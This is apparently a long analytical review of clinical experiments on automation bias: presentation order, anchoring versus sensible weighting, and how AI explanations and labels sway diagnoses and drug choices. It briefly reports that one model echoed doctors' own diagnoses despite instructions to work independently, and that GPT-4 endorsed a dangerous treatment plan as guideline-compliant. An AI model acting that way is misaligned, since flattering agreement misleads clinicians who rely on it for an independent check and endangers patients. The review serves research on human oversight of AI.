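Much of the concern about AI-first work comes from mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy dropped sharply at every level of experience, according to RSNA (2023), the radiological society whose journal published the study. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions against assuming the drop would be as large in practice, because 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong and none of the 40 came from a real AI. The experiment shows that wrong advice misleads radiologists, but it doesn't show that the timing of the advice matters, because no group rated the mammograms before seeing the suggestion.

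Timing could matter because an early answer from the AI changes where people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study from July 2026 in which the AI wrongly suggested that some mammograms showed no cancer. The readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 percent. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time. Someone who searches the image before seeing the AI's answer at least does that search without its influence.

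In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's estimates together with the image. The others recorded their own answers, then saw the estimates and could revise. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed an answer when the AI disagreed.

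The AI outperformed the radiologists, so their lower agreement with it when they answered first is not a clear success for independent judgment. They avoided some of its errors but also missed some of its correct answers, and accuracy differed only marginally between the two orders. For findings that threatened the animal's life, the order had little effect on agreement. The radiologists who answered first may have anchored on the answer they had just recorded instead of the AI's.

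A 2026 mammography study tests more directly how often people follow wrong advice in each order. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan published it in European Radiology, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes it in detail. Six breast radiologists each read 200 exams three times, at least a month apart, once without AI, once with AI, and once with AI plus heat maps. They rated the exams using BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers secretly moved 30 percent of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

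Radiologists saw the AI's rating before making their own decision on half of the altered exams, and after it on the other half. When the AI's rating came second, the researchers counted how often a radiologist switched from a correct first rating to the AI's wrong one.

| When the AI's rating appeared | Followed the wrong rating | Followed it with a heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist's decision | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
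| After the radiologist's decision | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Without heat maps, the two orders differ by four readings. If we treat every reading as independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 8 points in favour of AI-first to 12 points in favour of AI-second. The study cannot rule out a moderate effect of order, but it shows no sign of a large one.

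The two rates also measure slightly different things. A radiologist who would have chosen the wrong category anyway counts as having followed the AI when it came first, but when it came second, only one who started with the right answer can count as having followed it. On the unaltered exams, the radiologists were right 86.2 percent of the time without AI. If their first ratings were equally good here, only about 155 of the 180 AI-second readings could have counted, and the 61 that did are 39 percent of those. So the published figures may make showing the AI second look safer than it was.

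The rates are most likely so close because these radiologists gave the AI's rating about the same weight whenever it appeared. The small size of the errors probably contributed. Moving from one category to the next is a small change, especially in a borderline case, so choosing an answer first does little to stop a radiologist from adopting the AI's wrong rating. They might have defended their first answer harder against a rating three categories away.

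In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before opening the AI's output and calls this the cheapest protection against anchoring. His own study gives that advice little support. It may still be good advice, because a recorded first opinion lets a hospital see when the AI changed someone's mind.

Heat maps made far more difference than order, although Pesapane warns in the same essay that they can make a wrong assessment more convincing. After statistical adjustment, heat maps lowered the odds of following a wrong rating by 44 percent with the AI first and 39 percent with the AI second. These figures may overstate how well heat maps would expose a real error. The researchers changed the ratings after the AI had produced them, so the heat maps probably still reflected the AI's original analysis and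 matched the wrong rating poorly. When an AI misreads an image by itself, its heat map comes from the same misreading. The radiologists also saw the heat maps in the last phase, on their third reading of the exams, which may also have affected the results.

### When AI-first work does better

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. The doctors worked through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its diagnoses and next steps before the doctor answered. In the other, the doctor answered first using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise the answer.

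| Measure | AI first | AI second |
|---|---|---|
| Average overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Score on final diagnosis and next steps | 8.9 points higher than AI second | – |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |

Doctors averaged 75 percent before they saw any AI output. The overall difference between the orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. Doctors who saw the AI output first had a statistically significant advantage on final diagnosis and next steps, though the confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 16 points). This seems to contradict the premise, because that part of the task is the closest to an action.

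However, the AI alone averaged 87 percent on these cases, so a doctor who simply copied it would have done well. A trial with an accurate AI mostly measures how much people gain from good advice, and anchoring on that advice would produce the same kind of gain. To measure the harm from anchoring, researchers would need more cases in which the AI was wrong.

The "next steps" were also further evaluation, such as another test, rather than treatment. The instructions called for up to three, and the trial combined the score for these steps with the score for the final diagnosis. An unnecessary blood test rarely does as much harm as a clot-dissolving drug can. The result therefore does not show that AI-first work leads doctors to approve better remediations.

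The order also changed the AI's advice. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them first, compared with 3 percent when it had worked independently. For next steps, the figures were 52 and 24 percent. The model sometimes followed the doctor despite instructions to disregard the doctor's input. So the AI-second doctors often received advice that was closer to a repetition of their own views than to a second opinion, which may explain part of their lower score. A hospital can avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before the doctor answers but showing the analysis afterwards.

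Doctors who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's can still change their minds, although committing seems to have made the veterinary radiologists stubborn. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, had five junior specialists diagnose difficult hormone disorders, then review an AI's output. When their first diagnosis was wrong and differed from the AI's, they corrected it between 35 and 47 percent of the time, depending on the doctor. They also sometimes adopted the AI's errors. The AI ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for junior specialists, so they had good reason to take its output seriously.

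What an AI tells people after they decide may matter as much as having them decide first. Earlier experiments found that people follow wrong advice less often if they decide before seeing the AI's explanation. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), this protection seemed to disappear when the explanation addressed the person's own choice and argued that the AI's was better. These people followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at someone's own answer is more persuasive. An AI that receives the doctor's diagnosis before it replies can make this kind of argument.

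The evidence that order alone matters is therefore mixed. Veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI more when they saw its diagnosis first, and so did some of the primary care doctors in the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, but order made little difference among the Milan radiologists.

### Anchoring or sensible weighting

Someone who moves toward an AI's answer may just be taking good advice, which is a problem for any study that treats the movement itself as anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) does this, though its evidence on time pressure is valuable. In the study, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate in view. They did half of the images in each round under time pressure.

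In about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had answered correctly alone answered incorrectly with the AI. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it did make the errors larger. Across all the images, the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did, and its influence grew when time was short. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

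Rosbach and colleagues interpret the AI's influence as moderate anchoring. They also explain a common measure of such influence, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 percent tumour cells, the AI suggests 60, and the expert settles on 50, the AI's weight is 10/20, or 0.5. Averaging two equally accurate, independent estimates is a good way to reduce error, and Rosbach and colleagues cite research that treats a weight of about 0.5 as rational. So experts who gave the AI nearly equal influence may have been using it well. Relying on the AI more when hurried can also be sensible, because an expert's own rushed estimate deserves less weight. Everyone saw the AI's estimate at the start of the second round, so the study cannot separate the effect of seeing it first from the effect of seeing it at all.

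In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) develops this objection by critiquing two experiments from 2022 by Rastogi and colleagues. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. The researchers told them the AI was 85 percent accurate and chose practice examples that fitted this claim, although the AI was much less accurate in the main task. In the second experiment, workers without the AI did better than workers with it on the cases the AI got wrong. Rastogi and colleagues took this as evidence that anchoring harms decisions.

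Collins replies that workers could have avoided this loss only by ignoring the AI completely, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told. He also notes that every condition that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice made them less likely to follow correct advice too, so overall accuracy hardly changed. He thinks people usually move too little toward a good algorithm's answer.

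He is right that counting how often people follow wrong answers cannot establish bias. His further claim, that people usually adjust too little, concerns average accuracy, and a reviewer of dangerous actions may reasonably care more about a few serious errors. His objection is also weaker against experiments that vary only the order in which people see the evidence. A person should reach the same conclusion from the same two pieces of evidence whichever came first, so if order alone changes the conclusion, sensible weighting cannot explain the change.

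An invented example shows what researchers would have to measure. A doctor has practiced with two AIs enough to know how accurate each one is. From the tracing alone, the doctor thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a clot, or odds of 0.67. The first AI reports a clot in 80 percent of patients who have one and 20 percent of patients who do not, and its errors are unrelated to the doctor's. If it reports a clot, the doctor should multiply the odds by 80/20, or 4, giving odds of 2.67, or a 73 percent chance. The second AI is useless because it reports clots equally often in patients with and without one, so its report should leave the doctor's estimate at 40 percent.

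| How the doctor treats the report | Useful AI, shown last | Useful AI, shown first | Useless AI, shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs it by the AI's accuracy | 73% | 73% | 40% |
| Anchors on whatever comes first | 60% | 85% | 55% |
| Trusts any AI too much | 85% | 85% | 60% |

Only the doctor who anchors reaches a different belief depending on whether the AI's diagnosis is seen first. The doctor who trusts any AI too much is just as biased, and researchers can detect this by checking whether the doctor's belief rises after a report from a useless AI. Tversky and Kahneman detected anchoring in a similar way, by showing that an irrelevant number from a wheel influenced people's estimates.

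We could not tell these doctors apart by counting their errors. Among 100 patients for whom the sensible doctor puts the chance of a clot at 73 percent, about 27 have no clot. If 73 percent is high enough to act on, the doctor follows wrong advice in all of those cases without being biased.

The useful data are therefore people's beliefs before and after the advice, the AI's real accuracy, and the accuracy people had reason to expect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) uses data of this kind and analyzes an earlier experiment in which people stated a belief, received advice labeled as human or AI, and stated their belief again. They updated similarly under both labels, which is some evidence against a special deference to machines.

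The Milan radiologists look more like the first or third doctor in the table than the second, because they followed wrong ratings about equally often in both orders. We can't tell which without knowing their beliefs. They did not know that the researchers had altered nearly a third of the ratings, so some of their revisions may have been reasonable responses to an AI they thought was better than it was. The veterinary radiologists look more like the second doctor, because order changed how often they agreed with the AI. But those who saw the AI's output first may also have examined the images less closely, and so had less evidence of their own to weigh.

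### The diagnosis before the action

None of these experiments separates the diagnosis from the action well enough to test whether it matters that the diagnosis is seen before the action. The two are hard to separate in mammography. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* notes that BI-RADS categories are directly linked to recommendations such as follow-up or biopsy, so a radiologist who accepts the wrong category has largely accepted the wrong action too.

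Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) scored the category and the management decision separately in a simulation with 20 radiology residents, reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. A test of whether order matters would also need to present the same diagnosis and the same proposed action in both orders, and no published experiment appears to have done this.

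*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) comes fairly close to testing the effect of order. It gave people an AI's answers to exam questions. Some people saw the AI's reasoning and then its answer, while others saw the answer and then an explanation defending it. But the reasoning and the explanation are different kinds of writing, so any difference in trust could come from either the text or the order.

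In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) changed only the order in which people read the text, though the setting was online shopping. They showed 278 participants four products. For each product, participants read the description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews themselves, with either the summary or the reviews first. After each step, participants rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend.

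The AI summary had more influence when people read it before the reviews. The reviews had similar influence in either position, and only the reviews could change an impression people had already formed. People said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summary sometimes influenced them more. Rating the product after every step may have strengthened the first impression, since people tend to stay consistent with an answer they have just given.

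If approval requests work similarly, a diagnosis at the top of the message would influence the reviewer more than a warning lower down, unless the reviewer considers the warning much more important. The comparison is loose, however, because a summary and a set of reviews are both evidence about whether the product is good, while the clot and the earlier bleed are not competing evidence on a single question.

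It is also unclear which order would be safer. A doctor who reads "Give tenecteplase" first may immediately open the chart to check whether this patient can have it. But the doctor would then read the diagnosis as a reason to give a drug they are already considering, which could make the proposal more convincing. In a three-line message, the order may hardly matter, since the doctor can take it all in at a glance and reread it.

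Researchers could cheaply test whether the order matters with the case of the man who had the brain bleed. Half the doctors would read the diagnosis and then the drug, and the other half would read the same two sentences in reverse order. The usual way to protect independent judgment is to have doctors record their own diagnosis beforehand, but that might not help this patient, because the AI's diagnosis is right.

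## From diagnosis to treatment in clinical experiments

The third premise is that belief in a diagnosis carries over to the action. None of the experiments on treatment decisions changes only how convincing a true diagnosis is. Researchers have changed the reasons given for a drug, the drug itself or the label given to a patient, so some of their results are much more relevant to this premise than others.

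### Causal beliefs and the choice of treatment

Clinicians link causes to treatments even without AI. Ahn, Proctor and Flanagan (2009) asked mental health clinicians to what extent various psychiatric disorders had biological, psychological or environmental causes. The clinicians expected medication to work better for disorders they saw as biological, and psychotherapy to work better for those they saw as psychological. They could be right, since medication does help more with some disorders than with others.

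In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians’ empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) had clinicians read about patients with the same disorders, but varied whether the explanation was biological or psychosocial. When it was biological, clinicians rated medication as more effective and psychotherapy as less effective, according to *The role of the communicated treatment rationale on treatment outcome*, a trial protocol that reviews this research. Patients seem to make the same connection. In a 2011 experiment by Lüllmann and colleagues, also described in the protocol, people with psychosis were more willing to take medication after receiving a biological account of schizophrenia.

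In the approval rule, these explanations changed e, the chance that the action works if the diagnosis is right. They could do this without making anyone surer that the patient had the disorder. Even when everyone is already certain of a diagnosis, the way its cause is explained can promote a treatment by making a particular remedy seem fitting. A message about a clot makes a clot-dissolving drug seem like the obvious treatment, but that explanation leaves out the man's earlier brain bleed.

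Reasoning from cause to treatment is often sound, as when a doctor chooses an antibiotic based on the bacterium causing an infection. But a person with inherited high blood pressure can still benefit from eating less salt, and a disorder with biological causes may respond well to psychotherapy. Also, Lebowitz and Ahn's clinicians rated treatments in general terms, which is different from prescribing one to a patient who shouldn't have it.

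### Explained drug recommendations

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment in which people had to choose a treatment. The participants were 257 medical students in the later years of their training at a hospital in Wuhan. Each student received 15 cases from a bank of 817 Chinese exam questions and had to choose the right drug from five options in each case. GPT-4o answered 73.4 percent of the 817 questions correctly. The students had averaged 61.7 percent on a ten-question test without AI.

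Students drew cards that put them in one of four groups. Two groups saw a single recommended drug, and the other two saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. One group in each pair also received a written explanation.

One case involved a 68-year-old man who had had a heart attack five years earlier and needed a drug to lower his blood fats. The AI gave atorvastatin a 70 percent chance of being the right choice and fenofibrate 30 percent. Its explanation covered his blood results and put him in a "very high-risk category". It then described atorvastatin as a potent first-line drug with proven benefit, and fenofibrate as less effective for his cholesterol.

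Khanna and colleagues write about diagnoses and diagnostic accuracy throughout, but the students were choosing a treatment, not making a diagnosis. The case had already told them about the heart attack and the blood results. The explanation also both described the man's condition and argued for the drug, so a student who switched to atorvastatin after reading it may have been convinced by the description or by the claims about atorvastatin. If the drug was wrong, the first would be an example of carry-over, while the second would only mean the student was misinformed about the drug. The experiment doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't separate cases where the AI misread the patient from cases where it chose the wrong drug.

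#### How they measured belief

The measure of belief is unusually good. Each student spread 100 points across the five drugs before seeing the AI's advice, and again afterwards. Each time, they earned an amount in yuan that depended on how close they had come:

payment = 2 − Σ (share of points on each drug − correct share)²

The correct share is 1 for the right drug and 0 for the others. A student who put all the points on the right drug earned 2 yuan, and one who put them all on a wrong drug earned nothing. Putting 70 points on the right drug and 30 on another earned 1.82 yuan. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, students could expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believed.

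"Accuracy" in this experiment means the share of points that students assigned to the right drug. A loss of five points is a shift in belief that won't always change which drug a student would prescribe. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, after the students had seen the advice.

| Advice | AI right, no explanation | AI right, explanation | AI wrong, no explanation | AI wrong, explanation |
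|---|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0 | 95.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7 | 91.7 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| Both formats together | 87.4 | 93.7 | 14.3 | 9.4 |

Overall, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 8.0) when it was wrong. Since the AI was right 73 percent of the time, the net gain was about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). These results, from a study of medical students and drugs, show the same pattern that Xu and colleagues found among untrained people looking at moles.

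The average loss of 4.9 points understates the effect on students who were initially right. When the AI was wrong, most students had been wrong beforehand too, so they had little accuracy to lose. Among those who had favoured the right drug before seeing the wrong advice, only 35.7 percent still chose it after seeing the recommendation alone, and 21.3 percent after seeing it with an explanation, a difference of 14.4 points. These students are the main concern for approvals, because they began with a good reason to turn the recommendation down.

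Among students who first chose the wrong drug and then got correct advice, explanations raised accuracy by 13.9 points. So the explanations strongly affected people who disagreed with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong.

#### The persuasiveness weight

Khanna and colleagues describe the effect with a modified version of Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI is right with probability μ, and that its errors fall equally on the four other drugs. A student's odds that the recommended drug is the right one should then change as follows, except for the last factor:

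new odds = old odds × 4μ/(1 − μ) × exp(λq)

The last factor is the persuasiveness weight. The number q, between 0 and 1, measures how good the explanation seems, and λ measures how strongly the reader responds to that. If λ is zero, the weight is 1, so the explanation has no effect.

A student who has no idea which drug is right puts 20 percent on each, which is odds of 0.25 for any one of them. With μ at 0.73, the recommendation alone multiplies the odds for the recommended drug by 10.8, to 2.7, or a probability of 73 percent. If the student also reads an explanation with q at 0.7, and the student's λ is 1, the explanation has a weight of about 2. The odds then rise to 5.4, and the student is 84 percent sure.

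The model assumes that explanations look equally good whether the AI is right or wrong, so the correct weight is always 1. This seems too strong an assumption for readers who know enough pharmacology to notice a false statement about a drug, though it may be roughly true for many students.

The formula also works in reverse. From a student's beliefs before and after the advice, it gives the AI accuracy that would have justified the change. A student who goes from 30 to 85 percent on the recommended drug is treating the AI as right about 77 percent of the time. (Khanna and colleagues give 85 percent for this example, but that isn't what their formula yields.)

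When the AI was wrong, students treated it as 75.8 percent accurate without an explanation and 79.2 percent accurate with one. Someone who could spot bad advice would have rated it far below its true accuracy of 73 percent in these cases. When the AI was right, the figures were 83.9 and 88.2 percent. Khanna and colleagues stress that 88.2 percent is 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, but most of that gap existed without any explanation, and it is reasonable to trust correct advice more than the AI's average advice.

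They also argue that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the size of belief changes more when the AI was wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks because students who already agreed with the AI could not move further toward its advice, and students already agreed more often when the AI was right.

#### Showing the AI's uncertainty

In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, when the AI was wrong, an explanation lowered students' performance by 6.6 points in the groups that saw probabilities and by only 3.1 points in the groups that saw a single drug. The researchers had expected probabilities to protect students from persuasive explanations. They suggest that the story in the explanation turns the AI's stated doubt into false certainty.

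That may be right, but the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could easily be due to chance. The levels in the table are also more encouraging than the changes, because students who saw probabilities and an explanation still had 11.6 percent on the right drug after wrong advice, slightly more than students who saw a single drug and no explanation. Probabilities seem to have helped, and explanations seem to have removed much of the benefit. Part of that benefit may have come from the second drug on the list, which was presumably sometimes the right one.

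GPT-4o's confidence was almost no help in spotting its errors. It was right 74.4 percent of the time in the roughly half of cases where its confidence exceeded the researchers' cut-off, one percentage point above its overall average. If the small hospital's system is no better at judging its own accuracy, the "96 percent confidence" in its message adds little to what the doctor would know from the system's overall record. Newer models may well do better, but a hospital would have to check.

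### A settled diagnosis and a wrong drug

An AI system can identify a disease correctly and still propose a dangerous treatment. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) tested two models that are now long out of date. They asked GPT-3.5 how to manage cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain, in a patient with HIV. Its detailed, orderly plan recommended starting HIV drugs as soon as possible, although a randomised trial had found that early treatment increases deaths in these patients. The plan also relied on medication to lower the pressure in the skull, when the standard treatment is to drain fluid. They then pasted the plan into GPT-4 for a second opinion, and its reply described the plan as comprehensive and in line with guidelines.

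Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested clinicians on this combination of a right diagnosis and a wrong treatment. Their 220 participants, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Every patient had major depression, and nothing in the case cast doubt on that diagnosis. Each description mentioned a fact that counted against certain drugs, a similar but irrelevant fact, and an earlier antidepressant that hadn't worked.

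Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient, giving 1 to a best choice, 0.5 to a fair one and 0 to a poor one. In the wrong recommendations, a drug rated 0 topped an otherwise reasonable list. For example, one patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure got a recommendation for venlafaxine, which guidelines advise against for such patients. Participants saw wrong recommendations with no explanation or with one of three kinds of explanation.

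| What clinicians saw | Average rating of the drug they chose |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| Right drug recommended | 0.384 |
| Wrong drug, no explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong drug, with a note that the advice used the patient's billing codes | 0.311 |
| Wrong drug, with four facts from the patient's history | 0.262 |
| Wrong drug, with relevant prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Wrong recommendations lowered the average rating from 0.357 to 0.299, so clinicians chose worse drugs even though the diagnosis was right. The experiment separates a wrong action from a wrong diagnosis more clearly than any other here. It doesn't show that belief in the diagnosis caused the worse choices, because Jacobs and colleagues never varied that belief, and a psychiatrist who just trusts the recommendation at the top of a list would choose the same drug.

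Jacobs and colleagues showed that wrong recommendations do harm, but left it uncertain whether explanations add to the harm. Clinicians did worst when the AI explained a wrong recommendation with facts from the patient's history, and only this kind of explanation left them significantly below their score without AI. However, they didn't do significantly worse with it than with a wrong recommendation alone.

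Choices were worst with facts about the patient and least bad with prescribing rules, which included contraindications. This order suggests that an account of the patient may make a drug seem fitting, while information about the drug may help people reject it. The confidence intervals for the two overlap, so the result does little more than justify a larger experiment.

These clinicians were not especially deferential to the recommendations. Even correct ones improved their choices only slightly, and the improvement could be due to chance. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent of the time for those who said they were extremely familiar with it.

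#### Doses for intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation had no extra effect on what doctors prescribed. In the experiment, 86 intensive-care doctors each worked through 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, they chose a rate for intravenous fluid and a dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, a dose recommended by an AI system, or the AI's dose with an explanation.

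Seeing the AI's dose shifted doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 millilitres an hour from what unaided doctors prescribed for the same patients. When the dose came with an explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. For the vasopressor, the shift was the same with or without an explanation.

This counts against the idea that reasons generally make an action easier to accept, but the reasons given here were weak. The explanation only listed which measurements had most influenced the AI, and several doctors said the measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues also suggest that the dose alone may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go. The doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and those who rated them higher did not follow the explained doses more closely.

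All the patients in the experiment had sepsis, so it included no wrong diagnosis. Doctors disagree about the best doses for sepsis, so nobody can say which shifts in dose were mistakes. Testing whether doctors would refuse a bad dose requires doses that are plainly unsafe, as in a later intensive-care simulation.

Khanna and colleagues tested students with fluent paragraphs that argued for a drug, while Nagendran and colleagues tested practising specialists with a bare list of measurements. Either difference could explain why only the students responded to the explanations. In Xu and colleagues' work on moles, written explanations misled untrained people more than heat maps did, which suggests that the format matters. An experiment that gave intensive-care doctors a well-written argument for a dose might get a less reassuring result.

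#### Scrambled reasons for a good dose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) kept the AI's recommended dose the same but made its explanation worse. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and its explanation. The explanation listed the ten facts about the patient that most affected the dose and how far each raised or lowered it.

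The clinicians' average distance from an expert panel's dose fell from 1.14 units when they worked alone to 1.01 when they saw the AI's dose and 0.89 when they also saw a genuine explanation. The last improvement could be due to chance. The clinicians' confidence rose more clearly, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 on a ten-point scale.

In a further test with ten cases, the researchers shuffled the explanations so that the facts no longer matched their effects. An expert checked that none of the shuffled explanations was accidentally plausible. The clinicians didn't know about the change. The benefit they had got from genuine explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, most of all for the junior clinicians.

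The AI's dose was the same whether the explanation was genuine or shuffled, so this is fairly direct evidence that the quality of the reasons affects how people judge the action. But the shuffled explanations gave bad reasons for a dose that was usually good, which is the reverse of the approval problem. Someone would have to pair a bad dose with good reasons to see whether clinicians accept it more readily.

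The measure of benefit is also a problem, because He and colleagues combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who noticed that the reasons were nonsense, kept the correct dose and felt less sure of it would score worse despite reacting sensibly. The small number of clinicians and cases also makes it hard to know how general the result is. Because the diagnosis was never in question, the experiment tested the effect of reasons for an action but not the effect of belief in the disease.

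### A false label on the patient

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) changed what physicians believed about their patients without giving reasons. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictional patients with the same invented disease. For each patient, they decided whether to give an experimental drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but these labels were meaningless.

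In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for both groups, and 70 percent of patients recovered with it and 20 percent without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70 percent recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to 100.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
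| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The labels had a large effect on treatment, which persisted even after the physicians had seen dozens of outcomes. Following the labels was reasonable for the first few patients, when the physicians had no other evidence, but by the sixtieth they had seen enough outcomes to know they shouldn't.

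The physicians' own decisions made this harder to notice. In the second experiment, the average physician treated 23 or 24 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, and so saw what happened without the drug in only six or seven. That doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the same physician left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated. About 13 of those would have recovered without the drug, the same proportion as among the treated, yet physicians rated the drug at 47.

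These experiments hold both the disease and the drug's real value constant, so they separate the diagnosis from the action. But the label is a claim about how well the drug works in a particular patient, which is e in the approval rule, so people should favour the drug if they believe the label. The experiments therefore show that a false belief about a patient can control treatment for a long time, but not that people treat more than their beliefs justify.

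The useless drug was also harmless in the task, so the action threshold was zero and giving the drug to everyone had no downside. The effectiveness ratings are therefore better evidence of error than the treatment rates. A drug with serious side effects would have made the physicians' decisions more informative, and possibly more careful.

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from 44 percent of the patients with the less favourable label. This matters for the design of approval systems because a false claim about a patient can lead people to reject the right action, and a hospital that counts only wrong approvals would miss these errors.

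It isn't clear how much of this has to do with AI. An earlier version of the experiment, with members of the public, produced the same pattern without presenting the labels as the work of an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who considered the AI more reliable did not follow its labels more closely. Vinas and colleagues also didn't tell the physicians whether the system had been validated, and most physicians probably assumed it had.

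### One answer for the diagnosis and the treatment

In some experiments, people see the diagnosis and the proposed action together and make a single decision, as with the "Approve" button in the small hospital. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* is the clearest example. Its 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, then accepted or rejected the two together. They accepted about five in six of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones.

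They accepted that many wrong recommendations even though they had good reason to be suspicious. After each case, they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. Eleven of the 21 recommendations were wrong, so it was clear by the later cases that the system was unreliable. Twenty-eight of the 68 accepted the first wrong recommendation, which came after four correct ones. Their trust fell over one set of cases but stayed about the same over the other.

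Participants gave only one answer per case, so these figures don't show whether they accepted the diagnosis, the action, or both. A nurse who accepted a wrong recommendation may have believed a false diagnosis, or doubted it but thought the proposed action harmless, or found it quicker to agree. The researchers could have added one question per case so that people accepted or rejected the diagnosis and the action separately. They also didn't test a less convincing diagnosis, so the 50 percent acceptance rate doesn't show how much persuasion contributed.

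A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, provides a better comparison but does not cover treatment. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

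Physicians with the altered suggestions averaged 73.3 percent, and the others averaged 84.9 percent. The adjusted difference was 14 points. Half of the suggestions were unaltered, so the loss on the altered half was probably about twice as large. The physicians could ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

This is strong evidence that wrong suggestions mislead even doctors who have learned to look for errors. The score combined the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps. Like the trial by Everett and colleagues, it covered what to test for next, not what to prescribe. A physician who believed a wrong diagnosis but ordered a test that would have exposed it got a low score without doing the patient much harm. The trial shows how planted errors affect diagnostic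 reasoning, but it didn't measure whether the physicians would have gone on to treat.

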